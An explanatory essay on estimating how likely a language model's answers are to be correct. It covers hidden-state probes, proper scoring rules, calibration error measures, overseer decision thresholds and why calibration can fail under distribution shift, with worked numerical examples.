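# Using internal model states to produce trustworthy confidence for human overseers

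## Confidence, calibration and the internal states of a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its factual answers, computer code and forecasts are often right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as fluently. Confidence estimation attempts to assign each answer a probability of being correct. Some methods take this probability from the text the model writes, and others from the numbers it computes internally while producing that text. The probability is most useful to an overseer, a person who decides whether to accept, check or reject what an AI system produces.

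Human overseers have too much AI output to check, and software teams already face this problem. Programmers submit finished changes to a colleague for review as "pull requests", and AI tools have greatly increased the number of requests but not the number of reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, in a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton have much better data, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. They found that after firms adopted AI coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and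 Yang, 2026) also finds that human bottlenecks keep much of the AI-driven increase in coding from reaching released software.

Chen and Stratton's firms responded by moving people into review, where they read each change for longer. Firms can only do this up to a point because, as Woodruff notes, 82.8% of the reviews fell to someone who already knew the code, and a firm can't quickly hire such people. Eventually somebody has to decide which changes get less reading.

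An overseer can use the probability that an answer is wrong to decide whether to check it, but only if that probability is accurate. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches every error, and an error that slips through takes two hundred minutes to repair. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%, so the overseer can accept an answer with a 97% chance of being right without checking it. But if answers marked 97% are right only 85% of the time, skipping the ten-minute check leads to an average of thirty minutes of repairs per answer, and the overseer won't notice the problem until those repairs are needed.

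### What a probe reads

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. By the upper layers, the list for the last word of a question contains information about the whole question. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

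A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) examines fairly small models, which have 24 to 36 layers and hundreds or thousands of numbers in each hidden state. These numbers result from training, and no engineer assigned them a meaning. They can still hold information that the model's text leaves out, such as a different date that the model nearly wrote.

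A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and returns a probability, here the probability that the model's answer is correct. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights on answers already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. They also choose which hidden states the probe uses. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses only those from the question, before the model has produced any answer, while *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) pools them across the prompt and the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

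Sarfati and colleagues give a reason for using a probe to estimate confidence from a model's hidden states. A model's written reasoning may omit or misdescribe the evidence that drove its answer, which also distorts a confidence figure given at the end of that reasoning. A probe bypasses the written reasoning, but it does not necessarily measure doubt. Fitting a probe finds whatever pattern in the hidden states correlated with correctness in the examples, and that pattern might be something like uncertainty or only the topic of the question.

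### Four places to get a confidence number

*Confidence over Time* (2026) divides the sources of confidence estimates in the usual way: what the model states, the probabilities of its words, agreement among repeated samples, and internal states, which probes read. These sources differ a good deal in what an overseer needs to use them.

The least demanding method is to ask the model. The prompt requests a percentage, and the model writes "73%" after its answer. This stated confidence adds a few tokens and works with any model that returns text. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three forms: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from certainty to no idea, and a choice between answering and passing when a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two. But the percentage is itself generated text, and nothing in ordinary next-word prediction ties "73%" to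 being right 73% of the time. Models learn from human writing, in which, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out, people mostly express doubt by hedging and seldom with exact figures.

Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it generates an answer, so it needs no training and almost no extra computation. For a multiple-choice question, one can rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one and use the largest as the confidence. Free text is harder because a fact can be worded in many ways, and a low probability may reflect an unusual phrasing rather than uncertainty about the fact. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) lists this ambiguity as the method's main limitation.

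It does need access to token probabilities, which the companies that sell the leading models have been withdrawing. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for these probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra doesn't have. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, lists such requests as ignored and the corresponding field as always empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the lack of probabilities in recent Gemini models was a bug. The reply said that the system was working as intended and no longer returns them for the 3.X generation.

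Measuring agreement among samples avoids the access problem because it needs only the model's text, but it costs more. The software asks the model the same question several times. Because generation involves chance, the answers can differ, and the share that agree serves as the confidence. The software can also group answers by meaning, so that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" count as the same answer. *No Answer Needed* reports that the method typically needs 10 to 20 answers per question, which is affordable for trivia but much less so for a coding agent that works for hours on each attempt. A model can also make the same mistake every time, in which case the method gives full confidence to a wrong answer.

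Running a trained probe takes little compute, since it needs only one pass of the text through the model and a small calculation. Building one requires more. The survey by Geng and colleagues classes probes as "white-box" methods, which need access to the model's internal states, and says these methods typically require specially annotated training data. Anyone can obtain the hidden states of a model whose weights are public, but only the company that runs a closed model can obtain them. A hospital or law firm that rents a closed model would therefore depend on the seller to build the probe, run it and pass on the confidence score. The survey describes a workaround in which an open model is given the same task and its confidence is used instead, but this helps only to the extent that the same tasks are difficult for both models.

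### Two ways for a number to be good

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. When a calibrated source gives answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The more often the bet wins, the better the discrimination. Neither property implies the other, as two artificial cases show.

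A probe can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might give 20% confidence to each of five right answers and 10% to each of five wrong ones. The ranking is perfect, but every number is wrong, since all of the answers marked 20% are correct and none of those marked 10% are. An overseer with time to check five answers could find all five wrong ones by starting with the lowest scores, but an overseer who accepts answers unread only if they score above 95% would accept none.

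If a model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right and a probe assigns 70% confidence to every answer, the probe is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. But the overseer learns only how accurate the batch is, not which answers to check. Ghosh and colleagues compare confidence that clusters in this way to that of a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

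Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a probe gives 20% confidence to answers that are almost certainly right, anyone with some checked answers can discover this and relabel the scale. Relabelling can't produce a ranking if the probe gives every answer the same confidence. Discrimination therefore seems to matter more to an overseer who only has to decide what to check first. An overseer who lets some answers through unread also needs calibration, because a ranking doesn't show how many of those answers are wrong.

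Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model got 450 of 500 history questions right and 250 of 500 chemistry questions, which together make up the thousand answers. The constant 70% matches its overall accuracy, but its accuracy is 90% in history and 50% in chemistry. If next month's questions are all about chemistry, half of the answers marked 70% will be wrong, even though neither the model nor the probe has changed.

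### When the conditions change

The move to an all-chemistry month is a distribution shift, which means that the data on which someone uses a probe differs from the data on which developers fitted it. Three kinds of shift matter here because an ordinary user of a language model is likely to meet them all.

The most obvious kind of shift is new subject matter. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a milder version from a more severe one. In the milder version, a probe fitted on general trivia might be applied to short science questions, where only the topics are new. In the more severe version, it might be applied to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where the form of the answer changes too. For code, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) covers shifts to a different set of programming problems and to a different programming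 language.

A probe can become less reliable on harder questions, even within a single subject. If developers fit a probe on school arithmetic that the model nearly always gets right, the examples contain hardly any cases of the model being unsure, so the probe has little from which to learn how uncertainty appears in the hidden states. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for material that a model has memorised or finds too easy. The problem gets worse as models improve, because they make few mistakes on question sets they often used to get wrong.

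A probe may stop working when its model is updated, because its weights refer to positions in that model's hidden states and further training can move information to other positions. An update also changes which questions the model gets right, so even a probe that still ranks answers well may give confidence scores that are too high or too low. Updates are frequent. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several versions of GPT-5, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. A confidence probe for a commercial model may last only months before someone has to refit it, or at least show that it still works.

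Overseers cannot easily solve this problem by testing under the right conditions, because the shift follows from the purpose of the probe. Fitting a probe requires answers that somebody can mark, so developers use trivia with an answer key, mathematics with known solutions, and programs with tests. Overseers want a confidence number for work that has no answer key and is slow to check or needs an expert. If they could easily mark those answers, they would do that and ignore the probe. Srey and colleagues describe a similar problem for developers, who find labels from the setting where the probe will be used expensive and so have only a probe fitted on standard question sets on the first day. The failure also gives no warning. A probe returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input, including inputs unlike any of its examples, so an overseer who sees 0.97 cannot tell from the number alone whether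 a thousand checked answers support it or none do.

The question is whether a probability read from a model's hidden states stays reliable when the questions, tasks or model change, so that a person supervising the model can act on it. Experiments on probes provide the most direct evidence, but they are recent and mostly use questions with known answers, whereas an overseer doesn't know the answers. Mathematics can establish how much a test on old data guarantees about new data, and under what assumptions. Weather services and hospitals have long given probabilities to people who had to act on them, and their records show how reliable those probabilities remained as conditions changed. Because an overseer can misuse even a reliable probability, studies of people who are shown confidence estimates are also relevant.

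## Theory: what scoring rules can establish about a confidence estimate

A scoring rule assigns each of a probe's confidences a penalty that depends on whether the answer was right, and the average penalty is the probe's score. The choice of rule matters because developers fit and select probes to do well under it. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described weather forecasters "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected because it would score better. Brier wanted a rule under which hedging would not improve a forecaster's score.

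### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an answer has probability $q$ of being right and a probe gives it confidence $p$. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One possible penalty is the distance between $p$ and $y$, which averages $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$. At $q=0.7$, the average penalty is 0.42 if the probe gives the true probability, but only 0.30 if it gives 1. A probe trained on this penalty would therefore give exaggerated estimates.

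Squaring the distance solves the problem. The squared penalty $(p-y)^2$, averaged over all answers, is the Brier score. Its expected value for one answer is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Only $(p-q)^2$ depends on the confidence. It is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives a lower expected penalty than stating any other number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule with this property strictly proper. A rule is merely proper if no number scores better in expectation than the true probability but some can tie with it. Accuracy is merely proper because, if any confidence above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the answer is right, 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score.

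The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, so the expected penalty has slope $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. The two scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident errors. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a wrong answer with confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 0.9999 the Brier penalty is almost unchanged, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 1 it is infinite.

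That severity suits tasks where false confidence is dangerous, but it also makes the logarithmic score very sensitive to mistakes in answer keys. A correct answer given at confidence 0.9999 but wrongly marked as an error adds as much penalty as about 900 correct answers at 0.99.

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score alone doesn't reveal whether a probe has a badly labelled scale or simply can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided it into three terms that keep these faults apart. Put answers with the same confidence into one group. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, its confidence is $P_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of its answers are right. The base rate, the share right in the whole set, is $\bar a$. Then

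$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The name "reliability" is confusing because the term measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate, and higher is better.

Suppose a probe gives confidence 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 0.5 to another 100, of which 40 are right. The base rate is 0.6. Each group's confidence is 0.1 too high, so reliability is $0.1^2=0.01$. Each group's accuracy lies 0.2 from the base rate, so resolution is $0.2^2=0.04$. Uncertainty is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The Brier score is therefore $0.01-0.04+0.24=0.21$.

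Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simpler way to read these terms. Relabelling the two groups with their actual accuracies, 0.8 and 0.4, lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, and this 0.01 reduction is the reliability term. Always giving 0.6 would score 0.24, which is 0.04 higher than the relabelled probe, and that difference is the resolution. So reliability is the part of the penalty that recalibration can remove, and resolution is the improvement that comes from how the probe sorts the answers. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that strictly proper scores in general have such a decomposition.

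The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, which is a property of the model and the questions, not the probe. This makes Brier scores from different question sets hard to compare. On a set where the model gets 95% right, a probe that always gives 0.95 scores 0.0475. That looks far better than 0.21, although the probe is useless for choosing which answers to check. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same cases.

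A skill score partly corrects for this by measuring improvement over a simple reference:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the probe}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}.$$

In the example, the reference always gives the base rate, 0.6, and the skill is $1-0.21/0.24=0.125$. The probe's penalty is therefore one eighth lower than the reference's.

A probe's skill score depends on the reference it is compared with. In the earlier case of equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, a probe that recognised only the subject could give 0.9 to history and 0.5 to chemistry, matching the model's accuracy in each, and its Brier score would be 0.17. Its skill is 0.19 against the overall base rate of 0.7, which scores 0.21, but zero against a reference that uses each subject's own base rate. An overseer who already knows which questions are chemistry learns nothing from this probe.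 Siegert makes the same point about weather forecasts, for which the long-run average is often too weak a reference and exaggerates what a forecast adds.

### Expected calibration error and its faults

Murphy's formula assumes that many answers share the same confidence, but a probe usually returns a different number for each. With one answer per group, every group's accuracy is 0 or 1, and the resolution term takes its maximum value even for a random probe. Analysts therefore put similar confidences into bins. Machine learning researchers most often use such bins for the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

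$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|a_m-\bar p_m\right|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers with average confidence $\bar p_m$ and accuracy $a_m$. In the example both bins have a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Few developers publish even this much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports on nine recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found no calibration figures in any.

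The worst fault of ECE is that a probe with no information can score perfectly. In the example, a probe that always gives 0.6 has an ECE of 0, while the probe that separates answers with 80% accuracy from answers with 40% accuracy has an ECE of 0.1. The Brier score, where lower is also better, ranks them correctly, with 0.24 for the constant probe and 0.21 for the other.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 answers at confidence 0.62 include 50 right ones, and 100 answers at 0.68 include 80 right ones. Bins 0.1 wide put all 200 together, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.65, so the ECE is 0. Bins 0.05 wide separate them, and the ECE becomes 0.12. Choosing bins is harder for stated confidence because models repeat a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on three question sets and found that each model's three most common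 values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases. Most bins are then nearly empty, and the ECE depends mainly on two or three of them.

Narrower bins stop errors from cancelling, but each bin then holds fewer answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right differs from 70% by 11 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average gap is about one point. A perfectly calibrated probe tested with ten answers per bin would look worse than the miscalibrated one in the example. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves for a closely related measure that the bias from these chance gaps fades only when the bins are few relative to the number of answers.

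*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of calibration error can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting. Its method fits a recalibration on some of the answers and measures how much that recalibration improves the score on the rest, which is similar to how Siegert interprets the reliability term. On average this underestimates the calibration error, whereas binning tends to overestimate it, so a cautious developer could report both estimates.

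Choosing methods by calibration error alone can make predictions much worse. Gupta and Ramdas compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers and judged them by a relative of ECE. The best-scoring method replaced each class's probability separately with the frequency observed in its bin, and did not rescale the results to add up to one. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) rescored the same predictions with the Brier score. On a set of images in 100 classes, this method cut the calibration term from 0.039 to 0.003, in hundredths, but the total score worsened from 0.327 to 0.865, and the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother recalibration curve, with rescaling, improved the total slightly to 0.320 and left accuracy at 77.3%. Recalibration itself therefore did not cause the damage, most of which the original measure did not cover.

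### Sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) states that the aim of forecasting is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. For a right-or-wrong question, a sharp confidence is near 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before knowing any outcomes, while measuring calibration requires the outcomes too.

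They illustrate the need for both with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. One simulated forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere and always issued the correct distribution. Another ignored the current state and issued the long-run distribution every time. A standard calibration check draws a histogram that should be flat, and it was flat for both forecasters. It was also essentially flat for two others whose forecasts contained deliberate errors.

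In Murphy's formula for the Brier score, a calibrated probe has a reliability term of zero and a resolution equal to the variance of its confidences. Among calibrated probes tested on the same answers, the one whose confidences vary most therefore has the lowest Brier score. Calibration has to come first because anyone can make a probe sharp by rounding every confidence to 0 or 1.

### From confidence to a decision

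An overseer doesn't experience an average score, only the cost of accepting wrong answers and checking right ones. Let accepting a wrong answer cost $a$ more than checking it would have, and let checking a right answer waste $b$. At a true confidence $p$, accepting loses $(1-p)a$ on average and checking loses $pb$. Accepting is better when

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With the ten-minute checks and 200-minute repairs of the earlier example, $b$ is 10 and $a$ is 190, so the threshold is $190/200=0.95$.

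Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's result that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from decisions made at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts more weight on those near 0 and 1. An overseer with a threshold of 0.95 makes only one of these decisions, so most of a Brier score reflects decisions the overseer will never face.

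Suppose two probes assign confidence to the same 1,000 answers, of which 475 are right. Probe A gives 0.97 to 500 answers, 425 of them right, and 0.10 to the other 500, 50 of them right. Probe B gives 0.99 to 200 answers, 198 of them right, and 0.35 to the other 800, 277 of them right. The overseer accepts any answer scored above 0.95 and checks the rest.

| | Brier score | AUROC | Accepted unread | Errors accepted | Total time (minutes) |
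|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.116 | 0.88 | 500 | 75 | 20,000 |
| Probe B | 0.183 | 0.71 | 200 | 2 | 8,400 |
| Checking everything | – | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Probe A is much better by Brier score and by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. But using it doubles the overseer's work compared with having no probe. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the lower half of the scale, where the overseer would check the answers anyway. Recalibrating probe A would lower its confidence of 0.97 to 0.85 and prevent the harm, but the overseer would then check everything and save no time. Only probe B identifies a group of answers that the overseer can safely leave unread.

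ECE favours B, at 0.003 against A's 0.06. When payoffs lie between fixed limits, ECE bounds what people lose by acting on the confidences as if they were accurate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls this bound loose, but even a tight bound can be too weak to help. In this task, A's ECE limits the loss to 12 minutes per answer, which is 0.06 times the 200 minutes lost to a missed error. The actual loss is ten minutes per answer, and neither figure is reassuring because checking an answer also takes ten minutes.

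Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed measuring the lost payoff directly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) distinguishes the loss in one particular decision from the largest loss in any decision with bounded payoffs. An overseer who knows the payoffs needs only the loss for that decision. A seller who doesn't know how customers will use a probe has more reason to report the largest loss. Under either measure, a small loss means that trusting the probe does little harm, but a probe that always gives the base rate also has a small loss.

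*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) explains the Murphy diagram, which plots the expected loss at every threshold and so can show differences that an average hides. Overseers can read the loss at their own threshold and see whether one probe is better at every threshold or only at some. According to the guide, chance variation in the outcomes also affects the curve, so a small difference at one threshold may be due to chance.

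### The EURO measure

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure for language models that takes the threshold into account. They call it expected utility renormalised by the oracle, or EURO. An "oracle" here is an imaginary estimator that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{EURO}(\tau)=\frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right, accepted}}+\tau\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right}}+\tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

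The oracle scores 1, and an estimator that makes every decision wrongly scores 0. The weights come from the penalties for wrong decisions, so at a threshold of 0.95, catching a wrong answer counts 19 times as much as accepting a right one. Subramani and colleagues also average EURO over all thresholds to get a single number, AUC-EURO.

At a threshold of 0.95, EURO ranks the two probes correctly, scoring A at 0.86 and B at 0.97. But checking everything scores 0.955, so a high EURO can mean that the overseer saved no time. The same thing happens in the paper's example of a model that is right half the time. One estimator gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, while another gives 0.5 to every answer. At a threshold of 0.9, both get a EURO of 0.9, because an overseer following either one would accept nothing.

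The averaged version has a similar weakness. In that example the constant 0.5 gets an ECE of 0 and an AUC-EURO of 0.75. It scores this high because of the averaging, which makes AUC-EURO equal to one minus the Brier score when exactly half of the answers are right, and always giving 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. With other base rates the two measures weight the thresholds differently, but a constant estimator still does well. Subramani and colleagues report an AUC-EURO of 0.777 for a base-rate estimator and 0.873 for a probe on a test in which models had to choose and fill in calls to software functions. As a skill score, the probe covers 43% of the distance from the base-rate estimator's score to a perfect score, which is respectable and easier to interpret than 0.873.

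EURO's advantage over the Brier score is therefore its value at a chosen threshold, provided the developer also reports what checking everything or accepting everything would score.

### The data behind a score

All of these measures are averages over answers with known outcomes. For probe B, two errors in 200 accepted answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6%, by the usual 95% interval. That is below the 5% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the overseer has fair grounds for accepting more answers of the same kind. But this depends on how closely the new answers resemble the original 200. If ten of the 200 were about chemistry and both errors were among them, the error rate in chemistry was 20%, which the overall rate doesn't show.

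Marking another 10,000 answers from the same source would narrow the 3.6%, but it wouldn't help with answers from other sources. The proof that $p=q$ gives the best expected score treats $q$ as fixed, so it doesn't establish that a probe whose confidences were close to the true probabilities on last year's questions will remain close on this year's. Nobody can compute a Brier score, an ECE or a EURO for the answers the overseer accepts unread, because nobody has marked them. Any claim about those answers needs a further assumption about how they resemble the tested ones.

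## Theory: why calibration can fail when conditions change

How much we can learn about new answers from a test on old ones depends on what has changed between them. Let $h$ be the hidden state that a probe reads, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers fitted and tested the probe on source data (subscript $S$), and an overseer uses it on target data (subscript $T$). The probe estimates $p_S(y=1\mid h)$, but the overseer needs $p_T(y=1\mid h)$.

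### Three kinds of change

The joint distribution of hidden states and outcomes factors in two ways:

$$p(h,y)=p(h)\,p(y\mid h)=p(y)\,p(h\mid y).$$

Theorists classify shifts by which of these factors change. In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes:

$$p_T(h)\neq p_S(h),\qquad p_T(y\mid h)=p_S(y\mid h).$$

A probe that returned the exact probability for every hidden state would stay calibrated under any such change. Ordinary calibration is weaker because it only has to hold on average across all answers with the same confidence. It can fail even when the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same, as happened with the constant 70% in the all-chemistry month.

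In label shift, the base rate changes, while right answers and wrong answers each keep the same spread of hidden states:

$$p_T(y)\neq p_S(y),\qquad p_T(h\mid y)=p_S(h\mid y).$$

When only the base rate of correct answers changes, the probe ranks answers as well as before. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of each. But the probe's confidences become too low if the base rate rises and too high if it falls.

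The remaining possibility, often called concept shift, is that $p_T(y\mid h)\neq p_S(y\mid h)$ in a way that a new base rate can't explain. The same hidden state now implies a different chance that the answer is right, perhaps because a fact has changed since the model's training or because an update has rearranged the hidden states. There is no limit to how badly the probe can perform in this case, and it may even rank wrong answers above right ones.

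Real shifts usually combine these. Harder questions, for example, tend to bring unfamiliar hidden states and a lower base rate together.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Label shift has an exact remedy, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive from Bayes' theorem. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If $\pi_S$ is the base rate in the source data, then

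$$\frac{p_S(y=1\mid h)}{p_S(y=0\mid h)}=\frac{p(h\mid y=1)}{p(h\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi_S}{1-\pi_S}.$$

The target odds follow the same formula with $\pi_T$ in place of $\pi_S$. The factor containing $h$ is the same in both, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$\text{odds}_T=\text{odds}_S\times\frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}.$$

Suppose the model's accuracy rises from 0.73 to 0.94, two figures that appear again in the experiments on unfamiliar data. The odds of a right answer rise from 2.7 to 15.7, so the correction multiplies every answer's odds by about 5.8. A confidence of 0.5 (odds of 1) becomes 0.85 (odds of 5.8), and a confidence of 0.2 becomes 0.59.

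Without the correction, an overseer who kept the earlier threshold of 0.95 would waste time here checking answers marked between 0.77 and 0.95, which are already reliable enough to accept. A fall in accuracy is more dangerous, because the overseer accepts unreliable answers unread. If accuracy drops from 0.94 to 0.73, an answer marked 0.95 has only a 77% chance of being right.

The formula requires the new base rate, which an overseer may not know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts from the old base rate, corrects every confidence, takes the average of the corrected confidences as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with two equally common classes in the training set. When the true share of one class in the test set was 90%, the procedure estimated 85.6%, and when it was 10%, it estimated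 14.7%. A significance test detected the change in all ten runs at every altered share, and raised no false alarms when the share was still 50%.

Those estimates are biased towards the old base rate, so corrections based on them are somewhat too small. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the procedure converges to the true base rate only if the classifier was completely calibrated on the source data.

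The larger doubt is whether label shift describes what happened. It fits a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and it would fit a developer who trains a probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and then uses it on the natural mix. It is less plausible when accuracy rises because the model improved. The remaining errors may be subtle, with hidden states much like those of right answers, and multiplying the odds by 5.8 would then give some of them far too much confidence.

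### Logistic recalibration

If someone has checked a sample of answers from the new setting, they can fit a correction without deciding which kind of shift occurred. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Logistic recalibration fits a straight line on this scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}p'=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}p.$$

Here $p$ is the old confidence and $p'$ the new one. The intercept $a$ moves all confidences up or down, and the slope $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. Several well-known methods are special cases of this formula.

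| Method | Intercept $a$ | Slope $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | logarithm of the odds multiplier | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | $1/T$, with $T$ fitted |
| Platt scaling | fitted | fitted |

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to a classifier's raw score before its conversion to a probability. For a simple probe, that raw score is the logit of its confidence, so Platt scaling multiplies the logit by the slope and adds the intercept. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number $T$, which, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes, is Platt scaling without the intercept. The base-rate correction changes only the intercept, because multiplying the odds by 5.8 adds $\ln 5.8\approx1.76$ to every logit.

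Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) by showing that adjusting a single number, $T$, was often enough to fix overconfident image and document classifiers. They assumed that the data for fitting and testing $T$ came from the same distribution. Temperature scaling is unsuitable under label shift because it leaves a confidence of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the value of $T$, and the answer in the example above needs 0.85. Even without a shift, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling left average predictions systematically different from the true class shares. This bias matters for anyone who uses those averages to estimate a new base rate.

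None of these methods can improve a useful ranking. If $b$ is positive, every pair of answers keeps its order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A negative $b$ reverses every pair and turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, but this helps only if the probe was worse than chance. A sample of checked answers can show whether a probe no longer tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones, in which case it needs new weights or new inputs.

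### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Without checked answers, an overseer may not be able to tell whether the probe is still calibrated, even with a large collection of unchecked ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a tax rule applies in various cases. A probe assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 600 of the answers and 0.2 to the other 400. In one scenario, the law has not changed since the model was trained, and 540 of the 600 answers and 80 of the 400 are right, so the probe is perfectly calibrated.

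In the other world, parliament has since reversed the rule, so that it applies exactly where it previously did not. The questions, answers, hidden states and confidences are the same, but every right answer is now wrong and vice versa. Only 60 of the 600 answers marked 0.9 are right, compared with 320 of the 400 marked 0.2. The ECE is 0.72 instead of 0, and the AUROC is 0.14 instead of 0.86.

Any procedure that uses only the unlabelled data receives the same input in both worlds and returns the same answer, which must be wrong in one of them. More unlabelled data doesn't help, because it would also be identical in both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can identify a classifier's accuracy on the target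 only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $p_T(y\mid h)$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) had already studied which assumptions about the two distributions a learner needs to succeed on the target.

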